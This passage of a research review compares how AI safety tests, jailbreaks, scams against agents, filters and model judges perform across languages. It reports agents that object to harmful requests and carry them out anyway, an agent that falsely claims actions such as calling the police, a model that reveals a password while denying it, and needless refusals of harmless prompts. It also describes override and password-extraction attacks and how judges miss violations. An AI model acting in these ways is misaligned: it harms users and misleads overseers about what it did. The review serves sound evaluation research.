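| Telugu | 80.1 (0.44–0.74) | 49.4 (0.87–1.69) | 61.4 (0.72–1.37) |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, which is evidence of a difference from English. French, Ukrainian and Urdu were riskier than English on Gemini 3 Flash, and Hindi and Telugu were safer than English on Qwen3-Next.

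Even if language made no difference, about one of the 18 intervals would exclude 1 by chance (18 × 5% = 0.9). A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% allowance for error among the 18 comparisons. Applied to the published intervals, it leaves two clear differences: a higher risk in Urdu on Gemini and a lower risk in Telugu on Qwen. Urdu and Telugu are both among the lower-resource languages in the test, and their risks differ in opposite directions, which supports the researchers' main conclusion.

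The results do not rule out an effect of language. GPT-5.1's interval for Hindi runs from almost no difference to nearly twice the English hazard. English also had the lowest ASR of the seven languages on both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. This is only weak evidence of an effect, because English would have a one-in-seven chance of having the lowest ASR on any one model even if language made no difference. All six ratios for a model also depend on the same English run, so an unusually safe run would raise all six.

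The researchers say that Urdu and Telugu appear only once among the two highest AgentHarm scores for each model, but in their appendix, either Urdu or Telugu is in the top two for all three models. The differences between languages are small, so the discrepancy doesn't overturn the conclusion, but it removes one of the arguments for it.

After ten plans, Qwen's ASR was only five points lower in Telugu than in English, but the middle of the hazard interval is about 0.57, so each plan was a little over half as likely to succeed. The researchers read the conversations and attributed this mainly to faulty tool use. The agent often took most of the harmful steps but produced a result that did not meet the attacker's goal. Its AgentHarm score was slightly higher in Telugu than in English (74.1 against 72.6). Qwen's lower hazard in Telugu is therefore poor evidence that its safeguards are stronger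 in that language.

An attacker who can switch languages succeeds on more prompts than one limited to English. GPT-5.1 failed on 77% of prompts in at least one of the seven languages, compared with 44% in English alone. Extra attempts may explain part of this gap, because using seven languages allowed 70 plans instead of 10, and the researchers did not test 70 plans in English. The combined rate would have been about 99% if failures in different languages had been independent, so the model tended to resist attacks on the same tasks in every language.

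### Checks on the result

English plans might have handicapped the attacker in other languages, so the researchers had the strategist write plans directly in French, Hindi and Telugu for Qwen and Gemini. The AgentHarm scores changed by no more than 2.2 points. In Hindi and Telugu, the native-language plans scored slightly lower on both models, so using English plans evidently hadn't caused the tests to miss much risk. However, a model wrote the native-language plans, and the underlying tasks stayed the same. A Telugu speaker starting from local crimes and institutions might find more failures.

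The messages also differed between languages, even when they followed the same plan. Another model rated how similar each message was in meaning to its English counterpart, with 1 meaning the same. French messages scored 0.75 and Telugu ones 0.51. Telugu may have scored lower because the rating model handles it poorly, or because the attacker strayed further from the English plan.

The researchers gave the agents harmless AgentHarm tasks to check whether poor language skills were hiding weaker safeguards. Across the three models and seven languages, scores ranged from 69.6 for GPT-5.1 in French to 79.2 for Qwen in English. Qwen scored 76.2 in Telugu.

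This makes a large loss of ability unlikely, but each harmless task was a single message. These tasks do not test whether an agent can keep track of a task over several turns in Telugu, which is where the researchers saw Qwen's tool use go wrong. A harmless version of the multi-turn plans would be a better control.

People also checked the two judges in all seven languages. When the completion checker marked a phase as complete, they agreed 99% of the time, and it found 94% of the phases they considered complete. For the refusal detector, the figures were 98% and 93%. These are strong results, but the completion check used only 260 samples, or about 37 per language if split evenly. If the checker found 80% of completed phases in Telugu and 96% in the other languages, the overall figure would still be about 94%.

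The choice of strategist mattered more than the choice of attacker or judge. With a weaker model as attacker and judge, AgentHarm scores in English, Ukrainian and Telugu stayed within three points of the original. Using the weaker model as strategist too cut the average score from about 70 to 59, and scores dropped sharply in all three languages. A team that writes weak plans could therefore wrongly conclude that an agent is safe, whichever language it tests in.

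### Filters that miss Telugu

The researchers also tested defences. They used OpenAI's Omni-Moderation service to filter both the user's messages and the agent's replies, and separately tried a safety prompt, which tells the agent to refuse when a conversation clearly reveals a harmful plan. The table shows how much each reduced Qwen's AgentHarm score on harmful tasks, as a relative change in per cent:

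| Language | Moderation filter | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English | 12.5 | 38.9 |
| Chinese | 12.0 | 38.2 |
| French | 17.2 | 34.8 |
| Ukrainian | 10.8 | 33.3 |
| Hindi | 7.7 | 40.5 |
| Urdu | 7.1 | 38.9 |
| Telugu | 2.4 | 36.7 |

The filter was about five times as effective in English as in Telugu. Without it, Qwen's score with five plans was about 68 in English and 71 in Telugu. The published reductions would bring these down to about 59 and 69. Adding the filter to an agent that is almost equally safe in both languages would therefore widen the gap from three points to ten.

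Llama Prompt Guard 2, a smaller filter from Meta, had little effect in any language. It reduced the score by 3.8% in English and not at all in Telugu. The researchers left Llama Guard out of the main test because it rejected 47% of harmless prompts.

The safety prompt worked about equally well in all seven languages and reduced scores on harmless tasks by about 6%. On GPT-5.1 and Gemini, which the researchers tested in English, Ukrainian and Telugu, it worked best in Telugu. This is probably because the safety prompt relies on the agent's grasp of the language, while a filter has to recognise the harm by itself. STING's messages are also especially hard for a filter to recognise as harmful, since each one is written to look innocent.

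### Why agents may differ from chatbots

The innocent appearance of these messages may also explain why language matters less in STING than in the early chatbot tests. A blunt harmful request tests whether a model recognises harm in a given language. When a plan hides the harm, the model often fails to refuse even in English, so there is less room for it to do worse in other languages. The manipulative instruction that Deng and colleagues added to their prompts similarly narrowed ChatGPT's relative language gap.

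Agents also need to act competently to do harm. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* measured willingness and harm separately. Its researchers gave ten models a harmful request and the address of a web page that would help with it. They recorded whether the model opened the page and, if it did, whether its answer was harmful. There was no persona or attack plan, the requests were machine translations, and GPT-4o graded the answers in their original language. The table gives averages in per cent for two groups of four models:

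| Models and measure | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial: opened the page | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 |
| Commercial: harmful answer after opening it | 46.5 | 67.2 | 60.7 |
| Small downloadable: opened the page | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 |
| Small downloadable: harmful answer after opening it | 64.3 | 58.4 | 52.7 |

The small models opened the page more often outside English but gave harmful answers less often afterwards, mainly because they misunderstood the requests. These two effects partly cancel out, so an overall failure rate could make language seem unimportant. The commercial models opened the page more often outside English and also gave harmful answers more often afterwards.

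Across all ten models, the share that opened the page rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other languages. A general increase in tool use does not explain this, because the commercial models' rate for harmless requests was near 95% in both English and Igbo, while their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. When the request contained no address, four commercial models also looked for web pages more often in languages other than English.

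These results seem to contradict STING, perhaps partly because the two studies covered different sets of languages. The commercial models' large rise in opening pages came from Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, none of which STING covered. In Chinese and Hindi, which both studies tested, the rise was less than five points. The rise in harmful answers in those two languages is harder to reconcile with STING. The difference may come from how direct the requests were, or from the choice of models, since the studies had none in common.

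A larger comparison, *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), found that language had a modest effect. It tested 30 models on 108 unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. The researchers wrote the requests in Portuguese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Each test was a single message with no persona or attack plan, though it sometimes included a sentence of social pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini judged both what the models said and what they did.

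When the system prompt told the agents to refuse unethical requests, 14 models did worse in Hindi than in English, four did better and 12 tied, mostly with failure rates of zero in both languages. The increases in failure rates over English were statistically significant in Hindi and Portuguese after a correction for multiple comparisons, but not in Spanish or Chinese. Without the ethical instructions, the increases were significant in Hindi and Spanish, but the Hindi increase was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the scenarios with complete results.

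The system prompt mattered more than language for most models. Removing the ethical instructions raised the overall rate of harmful actions from 2.8% to 13.6%. But some models behaved very differently across languages even with the instructions. Llama 3.1 8B acted harmfully on 1.2% of English requests and 40.2% of Hindi ones.

Agents also sometimes objected to a harmful request but carried it out anyway, in about 9% of the cases where they made a meaningful tool call. The share ranged from 3% in Spanish to 16% in Chinese, so a judge that reads only the agent's text could underestimate failures by different amounts in different languages. The exact figures are uncertain because Bonás and colleagues checked their judge against only 83 Portuguese cases, and a third of the cases it put in this category did not belong there.

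### Scams in Chinese and English

STING's simulated user is a criminal who wants the agent's help. In two November 2026 studies, the agent instead works for an honest person, and a scammer tries to trick the agent into sending money or revealing private information.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 160 tasks each in Chinese and English. GPT-5.4 plays the scammer, who might pose as a colleague or a relative in hospital. The same group's follow-up, *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), adds forged images, documents, websites and videos. It has 316 Chinese and 292 English tasks, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the scammer.

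In both studies, each language has its own personas, attack plans and simulated apps, such as Alipay in Chinese and PayPal in English. The conversations are in the language of the task. Records of the agent's actions determine whether a scam succeeded, so no judge has to interpret the replies for that purpose. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the developers whose models appear in both studies:

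| Models (*SEA*, then *Multimodal-SEA*) | *SEA*, Chinese | *SEA*, English | *Multimodal-SEA*, Chinese | *Multimodal-SEA*, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 5 | 35.0 | 40.6 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Kimi 2.5, K3 | 36.2 | 50.0 | 23.7 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.1, 3.8 Flash | 52.5 | 38.8 | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| MiniMax 2.7, M3 | 58.1 | 39.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |
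| GLM-5, 5.3 Flash | 61.8 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, 3.8 Flash | 75.6 | 75.0 | 29.1 | 18.8 |

The text-only study tested ten models in both languages. Five did worse in English and five in Chinese, and the averages were similar (58% in Chinese and 60% in English). But some models had gaps between languages that were too large to attribute to chance, including 25 points for GPT-5.4 and 19 points in the opposite direction for MiniMax.

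With forged media, six of the seven models did worse in Chinese, and the overall ASR was 23.3% in Chinese and 17.4% in English. The gap reversed between studies for Claude, Kimi and Gemini, and GPT's 25-point gap almost disappeared. The models, scammers and tasks had all changed, so these differences don't show that any developer improved its safeguards in one language.

The gap between languages can depend on the attack, even with the same model and tasks. In the text-only study, Kimi's attack success rate was 14 points higher in English than in Chinese, but it was seven points higher in Chinese when the scammer also inserted commands meant to override the agent's instructions.

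A safety prompt can have different side effects in Chinese and English. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) against GLM-5 in both languages, but in Chinese it also increased the number of times the agent falsely claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, from 187 to 221. In English, that number barely changed (130 and 131).

The text-only study concludes that resistance to scams depends on language. The follow-up does not attribute the gap to language or culture alone, because the Chinese and English tasks are not translations of each other and have different storylines. The same caution applies to the text-only results, where the gap varied greatly by subject. Workplace scams succeeded in 31.7% of Chinese tasks and 65.0% of English ones, while payment scams differed by less than five points. The English workplace tasks may have been more persuasive, or the agents may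 have been more willing to obey a boss who wrote in English.

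## Who grades the replies: a ten-language test by government institutes

Payment records can show whether a scam on an agent succeeded, but most safety tests depend on reading the replies. In the run-up to February 2025, AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested how well a model can grade replies in ten languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), on 10 February 2025. The full report came out in mid-2025, according to Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*. The research paper, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026.

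### How the exercise worked

The institutes drew 699 prompts from three public test sets. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, many of which tried to make the target ignore its instructions or reveal a password. The other 448 covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. People and machines translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. This produced over 6,000 translated prompts, though only part of the set was translated into some languages.

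The targets were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, though newer models have since overtaken both. Each test was a single message and reply, with no persona or attack plan. The user messages were in the language being tested, but the targets could reply in any language. A third model, which the researchers do not name, judged the replies without translating them and gave its reasons in English. Human graders then reviewed the same replies, and their verdicts overrode the judge's.

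### Safety by language and type of harm

Vij and colleagues report acceptability, the share of replies that people considered safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for model A and 73.7% for model B (the paper doesn't reveal which model is which). In every language, it was above 80% for model A and above 60% for model B. Acceptability tended to be slightly lower in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points.

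Jailbreaking had the lowest acceptability, at about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. According to the Japanese team, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other, the rates were 33% and 23%. The Korean team found 127 cases in which an attack succeeded in only one language, 98 in Korean and 29 in English.

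Safeguards for intellectual property were the strongest in most languages. For privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language on model A and 14 points below on model B. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates its weakness, because one of them is likely to do well by chance. The French team also found French 6 to 8 points safer than English on one set of privacy prompts, but that set had only 36 prompts, so the gap is two or three replies per model.

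Averages over all the prompts can hide such differences. French and English were only about one point apart overall, but both models resisted jailbreaking 8 to 10 points better in English.

### Where the judge and the people disagreed

The table shows how often the judge's verdicts differed from those of the human graders, and whether the language's test included the jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreements in every language other than English that had them:

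| Language | Disagreement (%) | Jailbreaking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9 | yes |
| Telugu | 15.0 | apparently not |
| Mandarin | 10.6 | yes |
| Farsi | 8.9 | no |
| French | 8.3 | yes |
| Korean | 6.7 | yes |
| English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5 or less | yes |
| Cantonese | 5 or less | no |

The February 2025 summary linked the judge's errors especially to languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full results don't fit this explanation well, because disagreement was highest in Japanese and low in Kiswahili. The Telugu and Farsi figures might have been even higher with the jailbreaking prompts.

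These percentages also seem to mix disagreements about whether a reply was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge and the human graders agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, but on two of the three test sets they disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases. The overall French disagreement rate of 8.3% therefore probably comes mostly from disagreements about refusals, which need not affect the attack success rate (ASR).

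The Japanese team published a fuller breakdown for the 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property:

| Replies to Japanese prompts | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Violations the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable replies the judge wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals the judge missed | 85 | 74 |

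The attack success rate (ASR) was about 10% for model 1 and 3% for model 2 according to the judge, but 20% and 7.5% according to the human graders. For model 2, the judge agreed with people on whether a reply was acceptable in 95% of cases, yet it missed nearly two thirds of the violations. Agreement can be high despite such misses because most replies are harmless.

The graders could see the judge's verdict and the name of the target. This may have drawn their grades towards the judge's, so the true error rate could be higher. It might also help explain why they never overturned a verdict of "unacceptable". The paper has no matching table for English, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem was specific to Japanese.

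### What the judge got wrong

Disagreements most often arose when a reply began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often treated the warning as enough to make the reply safe. One French reply, for example, warned that removing a shop's security tag might be illegal, then listed ways to do it. Another French reply declined to reveal a password but then gave the real one, claiming it was not the password, and the judge recorded the attack as failed.

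Polite refusals caused the opposite problem. Farsi replies often explained the issue before declining, and some never declined explicitly, but the judge generally detected a refusal only when it came at the start. The Canadian team suggests that these replies reflect Farsi manners, since an outright refusal can seem rude. The judge also missed small but harmful details. In one case, the target declined to disclose defence secrets but then recommended messaging apps for sharing such information.

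Many replies were in the wrong language. On the 400 Japanese prompts, 62% of outputs were in English, so poor comprehension of Japanese can't fully explain the judge's errors there. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. With Cantonese prompts, the same kind of test mostly measured other languages:

| Language of reply to Cantonese prompts | One model (%) | The other (%) |
|---|---|---|
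| English | 50 | 3 |
| Mandarin | 42 | 43 |
| Mixed Cantonese and Mandarin | 7 | 42 |

Some errors came from the prompts. In a request about handwriting, a Malay translation replaced "forge" with a neutral word for "copy", which made the request sound more innocent. The Cantonese grader, who applied Canadian law, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright in Canada, so a request meant to test copyright infringement was legal there. In Telugu, many replies counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant or unreadable.

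Human grading had its own problems. Farsi and Telugu had one grader each. Korean had four, who often disagreed, and individual graders sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Still, more than 80% of the differences in verdict between an English reply and its counterpart in another language were caused by real differences in content.

### How a judge can reverse the order of two languages

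A judge that misses more violations in one language can make the less safe language look safer. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 replies in English and 1,000 in Japanese, with these invented results:

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | 200 | 300 |
| Violations the judge catches | 190 (95%) | 165 (55%) |
| Safe replies it wrongly flags | 40 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Total it reports as violations | 230 | 200 |
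| Actual ASR | 20% | 30% |
| ASR according to the judge | 23% | 20% |

The target fails more often in Japanese, but the judge reports a higher failure rate in English. A larger test would not correct this, because the judge would make the same errors on the additional replies.

### Correcting the rate with a human-graded sample

By grading a random sample in each language, people can estimate *h*, the share of violations that the judge catches, and *f*, the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. If *p* is the ASR according to the judge, solving the earlier formula, *p* = *hα* + *f*(1 − *α*), for the true rate *α* gives

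*α* = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for using an imperfect test to measure how common a condition is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with a confidence interval that allows for errors in *h* and *f* as well as *p*.

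In the example, people grade a separate sample of 200 replies per language. They find 60 violations in Japanese, of which the judge caught 33, so *h* is 0.55. It also flagged 7 of the 140 safe replies, so *f* is 0.05. In English, it caught 38 of 40 violations and flagged 8 of 160 safe replies, which gives 0.95 and 0.05. The corrected rates are

Japanese: (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.55 − 0.05) = 30%

English: (0.23 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 20%

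The correction restores the right order, but with little certainty. The 95% interval is roughly 16% to 24% in English and 20% to 40% in Japanese. The Japanese interval is wide because *h* − *f* is only 0.5, and dividing by it doubles any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. In this example, the tester would get a more precise estimate for Japanese from the human grades alone, where 60 violations in 200 replies give an interval of about 24% to 36%.

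Another method in the same study, PPI++, starts from the violation rate found by human graders and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find violations in 28% of the sample, while the judge flags 18% of the sample and 20% of the full test. Because the judge's rate is two points higher on the full test, the tester raises the human estimate by part of that difference. With a weight of one half, the result is 29%. The method chooses the weight that gives the most precise estimate, so a poor judge has little influence.

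Testers who measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them assume that the rates are the same for every model and language. In the Japanese data, the judge caught 51% of model 1's violations with no false alarms. Applying those rates to model 2 would correct its ASR from 2.75% to 5.4%, still below the 7.5% that people found. With only 30 violations, chance could explain the difference. Reusing rates across languages is riskier, and a pooled accuracy figure, like those for STING's judges, can't replace separate rates for each language.

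### Grading the original or a translation

Translating replies into English before grading can change the verdicts. The researchers behind *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* had GPT-4o grade the same replies twice, first in the original language and then in English machine translation. All figures are percentages:

| Language | Harmful, original | Harmful, translated | Same verdict |
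|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 46.6 | 57.1 | 72.4 |
| Swahili | 51.4 | 58.8 | 83.1 |
| Lao | 49.3 | 58.7 | 82.7 |
| Haitian Creole | 48.7 | 51.3 | 94.7 |

The researchers selected these samples partly by the original verdicts, so the harmful shares are not typical failure rates. The changes in verdict after translation are more informative. In Igbo, 31 replies went from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe. The increases in harmful verdicts in Igbo and Swahili were too large to attribute to chance, while those in Lao and Haitian Creole were not. In a second set of Swahili replies, from a test in which the models were told to answer in Swahili, translation made almost no difference.

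GPT-4o may have missed harm in the Igbo originals, or the translator may have turned vague replies into clearer and more harmful ones. The verdicts also depended on the translator. When the researchers translated a sample of the Igbo replies with a second service, GPT-4o gave both English versions the same verdict only 72.6% of the time.

No native speakers graded the replies in these four languages, so it is unclear which version was more accurate. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the originals and found fewer harmful replies than GPT-4o did in every language, so the two checks gave opposite results. Native speakers did grade 400 replies each in English, Chinese and Hindi, and their scores matched GPT-4o's exactly for 85%, 81% and 78% of the replies.

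A judge's verdict can also change when only the language changes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six LLM judges. The team, which included people from the ten-language exercise, translated English replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. On violence, crime and other obvious harms, the judges' safety verdicts matched across languages 85% to 97% of the time.

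As in the Japanese results, high agreement could be misleading. One judge's safety verdicts on advice in fields such as finance matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but mostly because it gave nearly every reply the same label. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and that judge scored 0.09.

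Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On obvious harms, the six judges' agreement with one another about safety was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu. On regulated advice, it was about zero in every language, so they had no common standard.

The problem extends beyond safety. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judge models on a range of tasks in 25 languages and found average agreement across languages of about 0.3 on a similar scale. Zhou, Resck and colleagues, in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, found that judges' scores are systematically biased by language. A judge using a single pass mark can therefore accept far more replies in one language than in another.

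### Recommendations from the industry

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published on 7 July, cites the ten-language exercise as evidence that automated judges can differ materially from people. The brief concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks, but much of its advice would apply to other tests:

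- Validate a model judge separately in each language and cultural context.
- Report results by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how much the graders disagreed, not as a single overall score.
- Have native speakers conduct the attacks, and combine their knowledge with that of experts in the risk being tested.
- Do not rely only on machine-translated English tests.
- Test the model and the finished product separately, because a failure may come from the model or from the filters around it.

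The Frontier Model Forum also suggests dividing languages into tiers, with full testing for high-priority languages and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. Tests for jailbreaks should cover more languages than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can choose any language.

These are recommendations, and the brief sets no minimum accuracy for a judge or minimum number of replies for people to grade, so a developer could check 20 replies per language and still say it had validated its judge. Members also don't always report results by language. Two months after the brief, Anthropic published a figure for Claude Fable 5.1 that was pooled across languages, although it covered harmful requests in general.

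## Separating the effect of language from everything else

Even with perfect grading, a difference in attack success rate (ASR) between two languages can reflect the model, the prompts and chance as well as the language. Two 2026 studies try to separate these effects statistically. Both used single messages translated from English, with no persona or attack plan.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages to 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. From each configuration they collected ten replies to every prompt in every language, about 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 graded the replies using instructions in English.

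### A formula for the chance of a safe reply

The study borrows item response theory, which examiners use to tell a hard exam from a weak class. A student's chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here, the model is the student, the prompt is the question and a safe reply is a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

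- *θ* is the model's general robustness.
- *δ* is the change in that model's robustness in the language being tested.
- *β* is the difficulty of the prompt, which is high if models often fail on it.
- *γ* is the difficulty of processing the language, and is the same for every model and prompt.
- *τ* is the extra gap for this particular prompt in this particular language.
- *α* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

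The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns the result into a probability, so a result of zero becomes 50%. For English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero by definition, so "general" robustness means the model's robustness in English.

Suppose *α* is 2, *θ* is 1 and *β* is 0, and the Thai values are −0.2 for *δ*, 0.3 for *γ* and 0.5 for *τ*. These numbers are invented, but the language terms are close in size to typical values in the study. The table adds the Thai terms one at a time:

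| Terms included | Value in square brackets | Chance of a safe reply | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 88% | 12% |
| Thai, with *δ* | 0.8 | 83% | 17% |
| Thai, with *δ* and *γ* | 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Thai, with all three | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |

The prompt-specific gap seems to add 23 percentage points here, but it would add only 15 if it came first in the table. Each term has a fixed size inside the brackets, but its effect in percentage points depends on the order in which the terms are added. There is therefore no single way to divide a gap into points from language and points from the prompt.

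The same change in language can also produce gaps of very different sizes. With an easier prompt (*β* = −1), the same Thai values raise the ASR from 2% to 12%, a gap of 10 points instead of 38. For this reason alone, a test set full of requests that models nearly always refuse will tend to show small language gaps.

### Assumptions behind the separation

The replies alone cannot determine all the terms. For example, raising *γ* for Thai by 0.3 and lowering every Thai *τ* by 0.3 leaves every prediction unchanged. To choose between such solutions, Zhang and colleagues selected the 40 prompts that seemed to behave most similarly across languages and assumed that their *τ* was close to zero. They also assumed that *τ* was small for most other prompts and large for only a few.

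In simulations, this selection worked well when gaps were rare or when some made prompts harder and others made them easier. When half the prompts had gaps and every gap made its prompt harder, 60% of the 40 selected prompts had gaps, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. With the mixture of gaps estimated from the real data, 27% of the selected prompts had gaps. But the researchers had estimated that mixture using the same selection method, so they do not treat this result as independent confirmation.

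Readers can also infer more from the names of the terms than the method establishes. If clumsy translation weakened every Javanese prompt by the same amount, this would appear in *γ* as difficulty processing Javanese. A judge that was slightly too strict in Javanese would have the same effect.

### Models that fail most often in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in any other language: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so counting each one separately overstates the evidence. With one configuration per model, six of 16 were most vulnerable in English.

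The Grok configurations together had an attack success rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of that gap came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts from XSafety, another multilingual set, and 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English. Eight GPT configurations joined this group and eight Grok configurations left it. The reversal is evidently not limited to MultiJail, but which models do worst in English seems to depend on the prompts. Chance may also have affected these results more, because this test used one reply per prompt instead of ten.

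The pattern also occurs outside commercial models. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a 70B Llama model had an attack success rate of 11.9% in English, 6.8% in Bengali and 0.8% in Estonian. On the same test, a 32B OLMo model had a higher rate in Bengali (15.6%) than in English (4.1%).

To check whether poor comprehension explained the reversal, Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of misunderstanding in Grok's replies. It found them in about 2% of replies. With these excluded, the ASR in English was still 6 to 10 points higher than in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. But the check counted any reply that engaged with the content as genuine, so it would have missed a fluent, harmless answer to a misread request. The researchers also did not use harmless questions as controls.

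Excessive caution is another possible explanation. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small models in English and 11 other languages. One model refused harmful prompts at about the same rate in every language, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Such a model would get a better safety score on MultiJail, because the benchmark always counts a refusal as safe and GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the benchmark's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless in wording.

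Because models differ in opposite directions, language by itself is a poor predictor of failure. Zhang and colleagues tested how often different predictors gave a randomly chosen safe result a higher safety score than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where guessing would give 50%:

| Information used | Correct ranking (%) |
|---|---|
| Language | 53 |
| Model | 70 |
| Model and language | 71 |
| Prompt and language | 89 |
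| Full formula without *τ* | 89 |
| Full formula | 94 |

Adding the language to the formula improved the ranking by only one point. The particular request mattered far more, at least for these ten languages and mostly well-defended models. When the researchers predicted results for a language they had left out entirely, the formula still ranked 87.5% of pairs correctly. *τ* made no difference in that test because it can only be estimated from replies in the omitted language.

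### Where the prompt-specific gaps cluster

Large values of *τ* were most common in the languages with the least text. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%.

Zhang and colleagues found the largest gaps in physical crimes, especially theft, property crime and weapons, and smaller ones in discrimination. This would fit earlier research, which found that language models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

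The result for theft, however, depends heavily on one prompt, about starting a car without its key. That prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study. Among the 100 largest gaps, those for theft average 4.02, the highest of any category. Without the seven gaps from this prompt, the average falls to about 2.1, near the bottom of the list. Large gaps in so many languages suggest that the English version is unusual in some way, such as containing a slang term that models have learned to refuse.

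Mistranslation explains part of that prompt's results. In Bengali, it became a question about warming up a car. GPT-5.2 still marked 57% of the Bengali replies unsafe, so either the models inferred the original meaning or GPT-5.2 wrongly marked some harmless answers as unsafe. The Thai version had nearly as large a gap, but native speakers did not identify it as a severe mistranslation.

Those speakers checked 945 translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Native speakers had translated MultiJail, so human translation does not guarantee quality. Six of the 50 largest gaps in these languages involved severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. In Chinese, for example, a request about drugging somebody's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

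Across all prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. Translation errors were too rare to explain much of the total, even if each one has a large effect. The 1% also covers only differences between prompts, so the translations could still have a general weakness, which would appear in *γ*.

Cultural differences may explain some of the remaining gaps. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers, in 12 of them. They did not examine a matching group of prompts with small gaps, so it is unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusual.

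Differences in a model's skill across languages can also create a gap on certain prompts. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so a copyright test would make it look safer in Yoruba. The researchers left out the copyright prompts and found no unsafe replies to the remaining 75 prompts in English, compared with 35 out of 375 in five other languages. The small model therefore had a real language gap even without this source of error.

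### Selecting prompts that were safe in English

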